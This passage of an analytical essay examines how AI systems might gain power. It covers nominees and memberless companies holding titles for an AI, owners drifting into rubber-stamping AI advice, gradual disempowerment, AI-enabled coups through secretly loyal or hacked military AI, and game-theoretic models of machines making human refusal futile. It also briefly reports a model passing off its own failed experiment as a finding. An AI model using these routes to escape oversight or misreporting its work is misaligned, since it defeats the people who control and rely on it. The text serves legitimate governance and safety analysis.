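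Kolt worries about open-ended instructions like Luna's, such as a user telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It isn't clear which products, methods or risks the user has authorised, or when the agent should come back and ask. Andon Labs can deal with this because it can intervene at every point, by cancelling the card, telling the staff to ignore an instruction, or switching Luna off. Luna also depends on people in the shop. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants such as Felix Johnson, the store lead, who greet customers and restock the shelves.

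The arrangement works because Andon Labs wants Luna to run the shop. If the company ran out of money or lost interest, Luna would have no lease, card, staff or legal ground for complaint.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who is much less involved, giving a team of AI agents their first instructions and then leaving them without oversight. One agent finds a gap in the market, and another prepares a presentation for investors. If the agents break the law, it may be hard to hold the founder responsible for acts she neither ordered nor knew about. LoPucki thinks some people would hand over control for this reason, although a prosecutor might still charge them with recklessness for starting the company.

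### Employees, nominees and supporters

People can also be fronts, with or without a company. Employees give an AI system the least, because they usually have nothing in their own names that the system could use. If an employee takes a deed to the land registry, for example, the deed names the company. But the factory's staff can meet customers, go to the bank and appear in court for the company, all on the instructions of a manager they have never met. None of them has to believe in AI management, or even know about it, and if one leaves, the company can hire another.

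A nominee holds title in her own name on someone else's behalf, which is often legal. If a man pays for land and puts it in a friend's name, a court may well decide that the friend holds it in trust for him, and can order her to hand it over. An AI system can't bring such a claim, because it can't own the land or benefit from a trust. Its nominee would be free to sell the land unless a human being or company had a claim to the money that paid for it.

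Suppose a nominee holds the factory site, worth €1 million, and the system pays her €2,000 a month to do as it asks. At an interest rate of 0.5% a month, receiving those payments forever is worth 2,000 ÷ 0.005, or €400,000. She would do better to sell the site and keep the €1 million. The system would have to pay her €5,000 a month, or 6% of the site's value each year, to remove her financial reason to betray it. She might stay loyal for less because she had promised to or feared an investigation, but the system couldn't count on a court to enforce the promise.

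A nominee director has a further reason to resist instructions, because she is responsible for what she signs. British law requires directors to exercise independent judgement. It also treats someone as a shadow director if the company's directors usually follow that person's instructions, and a shadow director owes duties to the company too. But only a person can be a shadow director, so if the instructions come from an AI system, the nominee may be the only one who owes the company any duties.

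Willing supporters are a more durable front than hired ones because they want the system to be in charge. Bayern calls it "fragile" for a founder to stay on as an LLC's sole member just to keep the company in existence, since the founder could rewrite the operating agreement and take the profits. He thinks the arrangement would be less fragile if four like-minded people all remained members and agreed that nobody may interfere with the software unless all four consent.

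The difference can be large. If each supporter has a 10% chance each year of turning against the system and never changes back, a single founder has a 41% chance of turning within five years. The chance that all four will have turned by then is 0.41⁴, or about 3%. This assumes that they change their minds independently, but four friends who read the same newspaper would not. If the factory's AI system injured a worker, they might all turn against it at once.

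If the arrangement depends on secrecy, the four supporters also have to keep quiet. Requiring all four to consent to changes in the software doesn't stop one of them from talking to a journalist or regulator.

### Banks and courts

A bank can stop a company from using the money in its account without deciding who runs the company. Since 2018, American banks have generally had to identify any human who owns 25% or more of a company opening an account, and at least one human with significant responsibility for managing it. A memberless LLC would have trouble meeting this requirement truthfully. A company with a nominee could give the nominee's name, but if the nominee knew nothing about the business, the bank would have good reason to ask more questions.

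Banks also usually reserve the right to close an account after giving notice. The company would keep its claim to the balance, but it would need another bank before it could easily pay 100 people at the end of the month. The system could therefore lose control of the factory because a compliance officer had concerns about a form, even if it ran the factory very well.

Courts also sometimes make owners pay a company's debts if the owners have used it for fraud or treated its money as their own, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. English judges do this very rarely. LoPucki notes that putting one human being in charge of many companies gives a court a reason to disregard the separation between those companies. But this remedy only works if someone behind the company has money to take. An AI system has no money of its own, and a memberless LLC may have nobody else behind it.

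A judge can still act against the company itself by freezing its account, ordering the sale of its land, dissolving it, or appointing a receiver, an outsider who takes over its property for the creditors. The receiver would have the legal right to decide what the factory made and whether the AI system kept running. For an AI system that depends on its company's title, this would be as final as dismissal is for a human director. But the remedy is slow, and someone must first notice the problem and bring a case.

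### Finding the human behind a company

Registers of beneficial owners are meant to show which people ultimately own or control a company. When LoPucki wrote, most American states let people form companies without disclosing who was behind them, and Congress had been considering a disclosure law for nine years. He thought the law was unlikely to pass, but it did in January 2021, as the Corporate Transparency Act, and companies began reporting in 2024. Then, in March 2025, the US Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only certain foreign companies with a duty to report. Many states don't require an LLC to disclose its owners either, as *How to Count AIs* points out, so the outcome is largely what LoPucki expected.

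Britain, by contrast, has required companies to register the people with significant control over them since 2016, and in November 2025 it began requiring those people and all directors to verify their identities. EU member states also keep registers, but in 2022 the EU's highest court struck down the rule that opened them to the general public.

These registers list human beings, so they would reveal an AI system only indirectly. A British company that has no person with significant control must say so, and an official might wonder why. But if a human being owns all the shares, the company is right to register her even if an AI system makes every decision. Accurate registers would help a court find someone to hold responsible, but the factory's suppliers couldn't learn from them who was choosing the steel.

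A more direct approach is to register the AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal published in November, would attach each agent's obligations to a legal person and bar the registration of any agent whose ownership was unclear. Each agent would carry a digital credential that expires, and its software would have to report back at intervals. An agent that lost its owner would lose its authority when the credential expired or its software failed to report for too long. Systems in the scheme would then stop dealing with it. For example, if the factory's AI system had an expired credential, the bank's computer would reject its payment order.

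Leibo and colleagues consider a similar requirement that every AI system have a responsible owner or guardian. They explain that it can fail if the owner disappears, leaving an "orphan" system that nobody is responsible for. The law already has ways to give abandoned property a new owner, but Fagan (2026) warns in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that systems able to copy and govern themselves complicate rules that depend on tracing property to its owner. Expiring credentials address part of this problem because they cut off an orphan system without anyone having to find it or its former owner.

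Identifying an AI agent's owner isn't enough if the owner is a memberless company. An LLC is a legal person, so if it owned the AI system that ran it, the ownership would be clear. A registry would have to trace ownership from the agent through its company to a human being, and refuse to register the agent if the chain was circular. The A-corp proposal tries to preserve such a chain by disclosing owners, and the Delaware draft by always keeping a member outside the company. Even then, the person at the end of the chain might be a nominee whose identity has been verified but who doesn't know what the company does.

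## Humans who keep the titles while AI makes the decisions

An owner can hold every title honestly, know her business well, and still end up approving whatever an AI system recommends. Suppose one woman owns the factory, which she bought to make machine parts at a profit. She has her own aims and nobody pays her to follow the system, so she isn't a front. But its advice is good and she is busy, so after a year she signs most of what it drafts without reading it closely.

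### The right to decide and the facts needed to decide

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how a human boss can keep formal authority, the right to decide, while real authority passes to a subordinate. In their model, an owner and an adviser have to choose among several projects:

1. Each tries to find out what the projects are worth. Trying harder makes success more likely but costs more.
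2. If the adviser finds out, he recommends the project that suits him best.
3. If the owner has also found out, she picks the project that suits her best, whatever he recommended.
4. If she hasn't, she approves his recommendation, because some of the other projects would be disastrous and she can't tell which.

In the fourth case the adviser has real authority, although the owner could have refused. As long as the adviser's favourite project is usually decent for the owner too, approving it is the best she can do with what she knows.

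The model also shows when it is worth her while to learn more. Let B be her gain from her own favourite project, e the chance that the adviser finds something to recommend, and α the share of B that his favourite gives her on average. She gets B if she knows the facts, and can expect αeB if she relies on him. Learning the facts is therefore worth

(1 − αe)B

Suppose the right steel supplier is worth €10,000 to her, and the adviser's choice gives her 90% of that. If the adviser is a human who finds a supplier half the time, learning the facts herself is worth €5,500. If the adviser is an AI system that has the same preferences but always finds a supplier, learning the facts is worth only €1,000. An investigation that takes €2,000 of her time therefore makes sense with the human adviser but not with the AI system. She leaves the choice to the system because it always finds a supplier, even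 though its choices suit her no better than the human's did.

Aghion and Tirole identify other conditions that shift real authority to a subordinate. An urgent decision leaves the boss little time to investigate. Having several owners can also weaken supervision, because each gets only part of the benefit. If an investigation costs €2,000 and would save the company €3,000, a sole owner will do it. With three equal owners, each would gain only €1,000, so none of them will pay for it alone.

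The model's account of motivation fits AI systems less well. A human subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects, so a boss can benefit from being too busy to interfere. If an AI system works equally hard however often the owner refuses its proposals, she has no such reason to interfere less. But an AI system can produce far more proposals than a human adviser, which makes it harder for her to review them all.

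### Checking 1,000 recommendations

Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations a year, and the owner would disagree with 100 of them if she looked into them. She checks a random 5% and approves the rest. Of the 50 she checks, she overrules about 5. The other roughly 95 that she would have disagreed with take effect with her approval.

If each check takes two hours, she could do more at these prices:

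| Share checked | Hours a year | Recommendations overruled | Unwanted decisions that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| 20% | 400 | 20 | 80 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 100 | 0 |

Checking everything would take more than a full-time job. On average, she spends 20 hours to catch one unwanted decision. If her time is worth €100 an hour, that costs €2,000, so more checking is worthwhile only if the average unwanted decision would cost her more. If the system began making 10,000 recommendations a year and she still had only 100 hours to check them, she would overrule about 5 and leave about 995 unwanted decisions in place.

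A small random sample is more useful as a measurement. If she finds 5 bad recommendations in a sample of 50, that suggests she would reject about a tenth of the total, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

She can catch more by choosing what to check. Suppose 50 of the 100 unwanted recommendations are among the 100 that concern dismissals and large contracts. Checking those 100 takes 200 hours and catches 50, while checking 100 at random would catch about 10. Aghion and Tirole describe similar bosses, who build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. The system still makes the other 900 smaller decisions, which together could change the factory a great deal.

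A check is also worth little if all the information comes from the system. If the owner judges a steel order by the system's summary of the quotes, she will probably agree with the system.

Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring subordinates' real authority by how often their boss overrules them, but warn that subordinates hold back proposals they expect the boss to reject. The right to overrule can therefore matter even when nobody uses it. If a business owner never approves dismissals in December, an AI system may stop proposing them, and she gets her way without refusing anything. A year without refusals could mean that she has complete control or that she has none. She could find out which by changing one of her aims, without telling the system how to meet it, and checking whether its recommendations change.

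### How far people follow AI advice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving steps in advance to watching and intervening, so a fall in approvals doesn't prove that people have given up control. This may not apply to a factory owner deciding whether to dismiss someone, who can't test the decision first as programmers often can with code.

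Doctors in an experiment made less accurate diagnoses when an AI gave them wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a course in using AI and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, now an old model. For half of the doctors, the experimenters put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them fell by about 23 percentage points. The doctors evidently rejected some of the bad advice, but they still made more mistakes despite their training and freedom to ignore the system. The trial was small, and doctors might take more care with real patients.

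Trust seems to matter as well. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use AI at work and collected 936 examples of that use. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking about the task, and people who were more confident in themselves reported more. These are self-reports, so they can't show that trust caused the difference, but they fit the model's prediction that a better adviser gets less scrutiny.

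Less scrutiny can do harm when the AI's work is worse than a person's. The research group Epoch AI has tested how well models do its own work. In the first round, in October, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, where 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. In the November round, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

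A busy owner could easily miss some of the failures. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Hong and colleagues recognised the mistake because they knew how to run such an experiment. A manager who read only the conclusion might well have approved it.

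The owner could use a second AI system to do the checking. This might help, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so a copy of the model that gave the advice would be a poor choice to check it.

Epoch's staff now partly automate basic chart-making. Epoch dropped this task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Automating it is informed delegation, since the staff tested the model first and can still judge a chart. Hong and colleagues expect people to delegate more tasks in this way as models become good enough at them.

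### Handing over the keys

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Its essay *Takeover Not Required* (2025) argues that AI systems won't need to seize the economy because people will give it to them. The essay notes that companies connect the most capable systems to whatever they can because doing so makes money. If a system ever becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity, it will therefore probably be running much of the economy already.

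The essay explains why caution won't last by imagining two investment firms with equally good AI systems. One has a team that studies every recommended trade, and the other follows the recommendations blindly. If the systems reliably outperform human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can trade far more often. For example, if the careful firm makes 100 trades a day at an average profit of €50 and its rival makes 1,000 at €40, it earns €5,000 a day while its rival earns €40,000.

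The argument depends heavily on the word "reliably". If one unchecked trade in 100,000 also lost €5 million, the second firm would lose an average of €50 a trade, more than it earns. But such a loss would come only about once in 100 days, and by then the careful firm might have lost its clients. So competition can put firms that check at a disadvantage even where checking is the better policy in the long run. This pressure is weaker where speed matters less. The factory owner can spend two hours on a dismissal without losing a customer, and she can review a sample of small orders afterwards without delaying them.

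MIRI also rejects the reply that people could simply shut the systems down. It cites the US government's response to Thomas Edison's death in 1931, when officials considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights. MIRI concedes that people would accept far more disruption to avert a disaster than to pay tribute to someone, but argues that they would first have to agree that the disaster was real.

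Its hospital example is more persuasive. A hospital that saves 100 patients a week adopts an AI system and starts saving 200. If the managers later propose removing the system, nobody will call that a return to normal, because 100 more patients would die each week. Each improvement becomes the new minimum, so the system gets harder to remove even if nobody decides to make it permanent.

But the essay also notes that AI lowers the cost of changing software and that companies readily switch to a better model. This makes any one AI system easier to dismiss. The factory owner might replace her system every six months and still be unable to run the factory without one. She would then depend on AI in general, but no particular system would have secure power over her.

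### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to whole societies. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as votes and purchases, and partly because these systems have always needed them to work, spend, pay taxes and take part. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, even if no AI system plans this or seeks power.

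The factory's 100 staff can now strike or leave, so the owner has to take some account of what they want. If the AI system and its machines replace 90 of them, those 90 lose that leverage. If they each earned €40,000 a year, they also lose €3.6 million in annual wages, and other businesses have less reason to make what those workers want to buy. Companies might increasingly serve one another and their AI systems.

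Culture changes through what people write, watch, repeat and teach their children. If AI systems produce most cultural material and also choose what each person sees, ideas can spread because they suit those systems or hold attention, even if they make people's lives worse. People would then have less part in forming their own opinions.

A state needs its citizens' taxes and work. Governments that live off oil revenue often need less from their people and listen to them less, and a government that lived off taxes on automated companies might do the same. AI could also replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Elections might go on as before while the winners had less and less reason to care about the voters.

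Kulveit and colleagues argue that if humans lost influence in one area, they would lose it faster in the others. When workers lost income in the past, they could vote for a government that would tax and redistribute. That remedy is weaker if rich automated companies influence the government and AI systems shape what voters believe. People could then lose influence and be unable to regain it.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes more specific ways for this to happen in government, including two that don't require a model to disobey anyone. One is "unauditable authority", where AI systems make so many decisions, by methods so hard to inspect, that the usual oversight is inadequate. An office with 50 auditors faces the factory owner's problem on a much larger scale. The other is that a government which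 buys an AI model also gets the rules its developer trained it to follow, so some choices about values pass from elected officials to a company.

The economic argument alone, however, does not show that humanity would lose control. If a factory replaces its workers, the immediate winners are its owner and whoever sells it computing power, and they are human too. Power moves from many people to a few, which is serious, but humanity as a whole loses control only if those few also stop making the decisions. Aghion and Tirole's model helps explain why they might. An owner whose system always has an answer has less reason to find out the facts herself, even while her profits rise. But in the model she has reason to resume checking if the system's choices begin to suit her badly, because α falls and her own knowledge becomes worth more. To notice the fall, she needs at least some independent checks.

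*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, credits them with covering social, economic, political, military and legal risks together. It also describes a scenario in which people let AI systems run society and never challenge them. People's failure to challenge the systems needs more explanation than their decision to delegate, since workers who lose their jobs and voters who lose their influence usually complain.

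### Whether people could take the decisions back

The owner could tell the AI system tomorrow that she will make all the decisions herself. No law would have to change, and no court would hear an appeal from the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules and take the decisions back. It therefore counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost real influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it, so neither dependence nor a temporary loss of control is enough.

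The usual reply is that by the time the owner wants to take over, the skills, the staff and the alternatives may be gone. There is some evidence that skills can fade quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one growth that can become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and the patients or the workload may also have changed. If AI did cause the fall, doctors lost part of a well-practised skill within months, even though they were still doing some examinations without AI.

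Aghion and Tirole's model covers a boss who can take back a decision only at a cost, and does so when leaving it alone would do more harm. Suppose the system's unwanted decisions cost the owner €200,000 a year. In the first year, she could go back to human planning for €150,000, mostly to hire two planners, and recover the money in nine months. Five years later, the foremen who understood the schedule have retired, and her suppliers accept only orders in a format people can't easily produce. Going back would now cost €2 million, which would take ten years to recover. She might reasonably put up with decisions she would have stopped in the first year, although her legal right to stop them is the same.

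Competition could make this worse. If she alone returned to human planning, her costs would rise and her rivals' would not. Every owner might want to rely less on AI and still have good reason not to go first, much as each worker in the obedience game could want the director gone and still follow orders. Owners could solve this collectively, for example through a law requiring human planners everywhere, but only if the government could still pass and enforce it.

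The reply shows that the right to withdraw can become very hard to use. It doesn't show that people could never use it, because they can train planners again and write new software. For the loss to be permanent, something else would have to stop them from rebuilding, such as a state that no longer answered to them or machines that resisted. Meanwhile, the owner can make withdrawal easier with fairly little effort. If two foremen plan the shifts by hand for one week every quarter, she will know that someone still can, and she will have a schedule to compare with the system's.

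### Whether real authority is institutional power

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some AI systems are already centres of power in their own right. They propose treating such systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Their reason is that these systems now shape important outcomes with little human involvement, for example by screening job applicants and deciding on loans. They don't claim that the systems are persons or conscious.

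This describes the effects well but leaves out where the power to produce them comes from. In the factory, the AI system's information gives it influence over the owner, and that influence doesn't depend on collective acceptance. But the system only makes recommendations. The staff follow the schedule and the bank pays the steel merchant because the owner, who has the deontic powers to instruct them, has approved both.

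People have also held power this way. After President Woodrow Wilson had a stroke in 1919, his wife Edith decided which papers reached him. She held no public office, but officials acted on the notes she sent back because they took them to be the president's decisions.

A system with real authority of this kind therefore uses institutional power without holding it. It gets things done through rights that people accept, rather than through physical control or persuasion alone, but the owner holds all those rights. If she stops listening, the system has no claim to advise her, and none of the 100 staff would owe it an explanation. Albania's Diella would likewise have no claim to advise officials if they ignored it. The system also can't exercise the owner's rights if she openly refuses, whereas a human director with a fixed contract sometimes can.

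The system could still acquire informal authority of its own, like Sally's, if the staff came to follow the schedule because it came from the system, not because the owner had approved it. If the owner told a foreman to ignore the schedule and he did, the authority would still be hers. But if he said she had to clear it with the system first, and his colleagues agreed, they would have begun to accept the system's authority as well as hers.

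## Seizing physical control without recognition

Suppose the factory's owner dismisses the AI system, the staff ignore its schedule and the bank rejects its payment orders. The system can still send commands to the machines, and it locks the gate. Nobody accepts any longer that it has a right to anything, so it can use only the parts of the factory that work without anyone's agreement.

### What is left after everyone refuses

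| Part of the factory | After everyone refuses | What the system would need to go on using it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank balance | Useless to the system, because the bank rejects its orders | The bank's cooperation |
| Land title | Still the owner's, who can sell the site or ask the police to clear it | The registrar's cooperation |
| Ground and buildings | Still there | A way to keep people out |
| Staff | Free to go home | A threat, or something they want |
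| Electricity from the grid | Off as soon as the supplier disconnects the site | A generator and fuel |
| Machines | Still running | Power, steel and spare parts |
| Computers | Still running, perhaps including those that run the system | Power, cooling and replacement parts |

The system has lost the bank balance and the land title completely. The machines and computers still work, but only while someone or something maintains and defends them. Ownership provides much of that defence, because most people stay off land that belongs to someone else and the police remove those who don't. In Searle's example, a line of stones was enough to keep people out of a village because they accepted that it was closed to them. Without that acceptance, the AI system would need a wall that physically kept people out.

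It would also run out of supplies. If the factory has diesel for 10 days, steel for 30 and cutting tools for 60, the machines stop after 10 days. Solar panels might remove the need for diesel, but the steel would still run out on day 30. To carry on indefinitely, the system would have to make or seize everything the factory uses up, along with whatever is needed to produce those supplies.

### The case that force is not enough

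The political philosopher Hannah Arendt argued in *On Violence* (1970) that power and violence are opposites. She defined power as people's ability to act together, so it belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group stays together. Violence depends on tools such as guns, which can get instant obedience but, she thought, can never create power. She pointed out that slaves always outnumbered their owners, and argued that the owners stayed in control because they were organised and supported one another, not simply because they had better weapons.

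Arendt thought that violence can destroy power but can't replace it. In her view, Gandhi's nonviolent resistance succeeded against Britain but would have ended in a massacre if he had faced Stalin or Hitler.

On Arendt's definition, an AI system that seized the factory would have no power, however many machines it commanded. This is partly a difference in terminology, since Carlsmith would count the machines as power. But Arendt also makes a factual claim, much like Hume's and La Boétie's, that nobody can rule by violence alone because violence needs people to carry it out. She mentioned one possible exception in passing, which was remote when she wrote. Robot soldiers would remove the need for people, and might let one man kill anyone he liked by pushing a button.

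The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also doubt that an AI system could easily take control, though their reasons have little to do with violence. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes capability (what a system can do) from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, they think many people who worry about superintelligence assume that more capable models are automatically more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume this, so they look for safety mainly in institutions, incentives and regulation.

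Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many of the limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A factory system that became twice as good at planning would still have diesel for only 10 days. They also stress that benefits and harms come when people deploy a model, not when they develop it, which gives people many chances to intervene. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, they expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and a growing part of human work to consist of controlling AI.

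The argument is strong for limits like the diesel but weaker for rules, such as a company policy that an AI system may not operate the gate. Such a rule restrains a system only if the system follows it or people have made the system physically unable to break it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the limits "are (and should be)" external, so they are partly recommending something that companies might not do. They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves repeatedly.

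*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that intelligence has always gone together with the power to change one's environment. The most powerful people are not the cleverest, but they can hire clever people, such as physicists. A computer could likewise hire people and other AI systems. The essay also criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for comparing AI with people who are using AI, because every improvement in AI then helps the human side too. In chess, people using computers used to beat computers alone, but from about 2013 the human added nothing.

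The chess example is a good reason not to assume that people will always add something. But the point about hiring doesn't apply to a system that everyone has rejected. A physicist works for someone whose money she expects others to accept, so hiring her is a way to turn intelligence into institutional power. Without money that people would accept, the system in the factory could recruit only other machines, or people it could frighten or persuade.

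### Replacing the people a ruler depends on

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines the possibility that Arendt mentioned. Dictators need soldiers to fight for them, civil servants to carry out their decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, and soldiers' reluctance to obey illegal orders has been an important check on would-be dictators. Forethought argues that advanced AI could do all of these jobs while being loyal to a single person.

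A coup wouldn't require a fully automated army. Between 1950 and 2010 more than 200 coups succeeded, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from stepping in. Forethought describes four ways for someone to get control of enough military AI:

- A head of state could have military robots designed to put his orders above the law.
- Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which they would then build into later systems, including military ones.
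- People with much better hacking tools than everyone else could take over robots that an army already uses.
- A company or an official could secretly build a new force, with AI systems doing the design and robots doing the manufacturing.

The head of state starts with institutional power. Engineers accept that he is the commander-in-chief, so they build the robots to obey him. He would need acceptance only until the robots gave him physical control. The robots could then go on obeying him even after a court had removed him from office and every human being had stopped recognising him.

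Forethought worries mainly about human leaders, but adds that a leader might unknowingly use AI systems with aims of their own. The coup could then succeed at first, until the systems took power from the leader. In either case, machines would do the job of a tyrant's guards, who had to agree on whose orders they were enforcing. The machines would need only a way to check where a command came from.

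All of this requires AI far beyond what existed when Forethought published the report in April 2025. The report assumes AI systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Some of its proposed safeguards would make it possible again for a would-be dictator's forces to refuse orders. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and not to help with coups, buying military AI from several independent developers, and preventing any one person from commanding enough of it to seize power. If robots from three developers each checked whether an order was lawful, a would-be dictator would have to corrupt robots from more than one developer, much as he once had to win over more than one general.

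### The obedience game with machines

In the earlier game, obeying the new director was worth 5p − 2 and refusing was worth 0, where p was both her chance of prevailing and the share of the 100 staff who obeyed.

Now suppose the AI system takes the director's place without any right to it, and machines that always follow its commands do some of the 100 jobs. If a is the share of jobs that machines do, and h is the share of the remaining people who obey, then:

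p = a + (1 − a)h

Even if no human obeys, p still equals a, the share of jobs done by machines. So once that share exceeds 40%, p is always above 0.4, and each remaining worker does best to obey, regardless of what her colleagues do.

| Jobs done by machines | p if only one person obeys | What she can expect from obeying | What she gets from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | −1.95 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.21 | −0.95 | 0 |
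| 30 | 0.31 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 41 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.61 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.91 | 2.55 | 0 |

Automation matters even below 40%. With 20 machines, at least 21 of the other 80 staff have to obey before obeying is the better choice. With 30 machines, only 11 of the other 70 have to. If the system could convince everyone that 30 people would obey, 20 machines would be enough, because p would then be 0.5. Forethought notes that coups often succeed by seeming inevitable. In one of its scenarios, officers hack an AI adviser that most of the army uses and have it tell everyone that their coup already has wide support.

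Machines would also prevent the kind of collapse that Kuran describes. In the earlier example, 70 of the 100 staff disliked the director, and six refusals were enough to bring her down. If machines had replaced 45 of those 70, the machines would keep obeying whatever happened. The 30 staff who had no feelings about her refuse only when fewer than 40 of the 100 are obeying, so they would keep obeying too. At least 75 of the 100 would always obey.

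If the system can punish people for refusing, it needs fewer machines. Suppose a worker who refuses loses 1 if the system prevails. Refusing is then worth −p, and obeying is better when 5p − 2 > −p, that is, when p is above one third. So 34 machines would be enough.

The game's weakest assumption is that every job matters equally. Suppose machines do 60 jobs, and the remaining people are 35 packers and 5 electricians. The machines would soon stop without the electricians, so each electrician counts as much as 30 other workers. The total weight is 60 + 35 + 150, or 245. If no person obeys, the system's share is only 60 out of 245, or about 0.24. An electrician who obeyed alone would raise this to 0.37, still too low to make obeying worthwhile. General refusal is therefore stable again, although machines do most of the jobs. But if two electricians obeyed, the share would rise to 0.49 and everyone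 else would do best to obey.

Someone judging whether people could still resist an AI system should therefore ask which jobs it still needs people to do, and how few people do them. The number of robots is much less informative.

A worker who obeys an AI system because machines do most of the jobs hasn't accepted that the system has any right to command her. Like a mugger's victim, she would have no obligation to obey it if the machines broke down.

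### From gaining power to ruling people

Bales asks what would happen to people if AI systems did gain a great deal of power. He argues that people wouldn't necessarily lose out, because the idea that more power for one side always means less for the other confuses two meanings of "power". People are worse off, in that respect, when someone has illegitimate power over them. But power-to, the ability to do things, can increase for both sides. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do many new things, and her patients may be able to do more too.

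The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about power-to. An AI system that built a solar plant in an empty desert would gain power-to but might take nothing from anyone. The argument needs a further step to show that people would lose power.

Bales gives two such steps. An AI system might seek power over people to make use of their work, or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. Or it might harm people without trying to control them, by taking resources they need or changing the world in ways that suit them badly. He then distinguishes three kinds of human disempowerment:

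| Kind | What people lose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate power over them | The system locks the staff in and makes them work |
| Incapacitation | The ability to build good everyday lives | The system takes the town's electricity, and people can't heat their homes |
| Disenfranchisement | Humanity's influence over how civilisation develops | People live comfortably while AI systems decide what happens nearly everywhere |

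One kind can occur without the others. For example, people could keep control of most of the Earth while AI systems built a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People's daily lives might be excellent, but they would have no say in most of what happened. Bales leaves it partly open whether this should count as disempowerment, since that depends on how bad it would be.

It is also debatable whether an AI system would dominate people by paying them to work. On one view, power over people isn't domination if it benefits them. Bales thinks it can still be domination if the system isn't using the power for their benefit, although the benefits would count in its favour. This matters for the factory's staff, who might be paid well by a system that aimed only at output.

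How much people lose would depend heavily on what the AI systems were trying to do. A system that has to advise on a single share trade within the next minute has little use for a town's electricity, but one that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or methods, can always use more. Bales calls the second kind of goal broadly scoped. He thinks incapacitation and disenfranchisement are much more likely if AI systems have such goals, and considers it an open question whether they will. Many systems with modest goals might also do serious damage together.

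### The middle range of capability

Ruling people is worthwhile for an AI system only within a certain range of ability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system can't control people. A very strong one may have no need to, because people can't threaten it and machines do people's work better. A system between these extremes could control people and would still gain something by it.

If AI improves gradually, some systems will presumably pass through this range. But Bales notes that the range might not exist, because any system able to control people might already be too capable to need them. It might also be brief, because the system might lose interest in people as it improved.

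Uneven abilities make the middle range more likely. A system could be much better than people at hacking and much worse at replacing a pump. It would then have the means and a reason to threaten the electricians. Current models' abilities are already uneven, so this is more realistic than all abilities rising together.

A system above this range might still endanger people. It might have no use for the town's workers but still take its electricity. Bales quotes an extreme version of this worry from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that people are made of atoms that an AI could use for something else. That outcome requires a system with almost unlimited goals and the ability to take nearly everything, and Bales points out that nobody has established that such systems will exist.

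### Trade, law and force

Even a system that could seize what it wanted might do better by paying for it. Bales compares this with relations between countries, where even the winner of a war suffers losses and trade gives each side something to lose by fighting. An AI system that attacked people would also give them a strong reason to shut it down, and they could use other AI systems to help.

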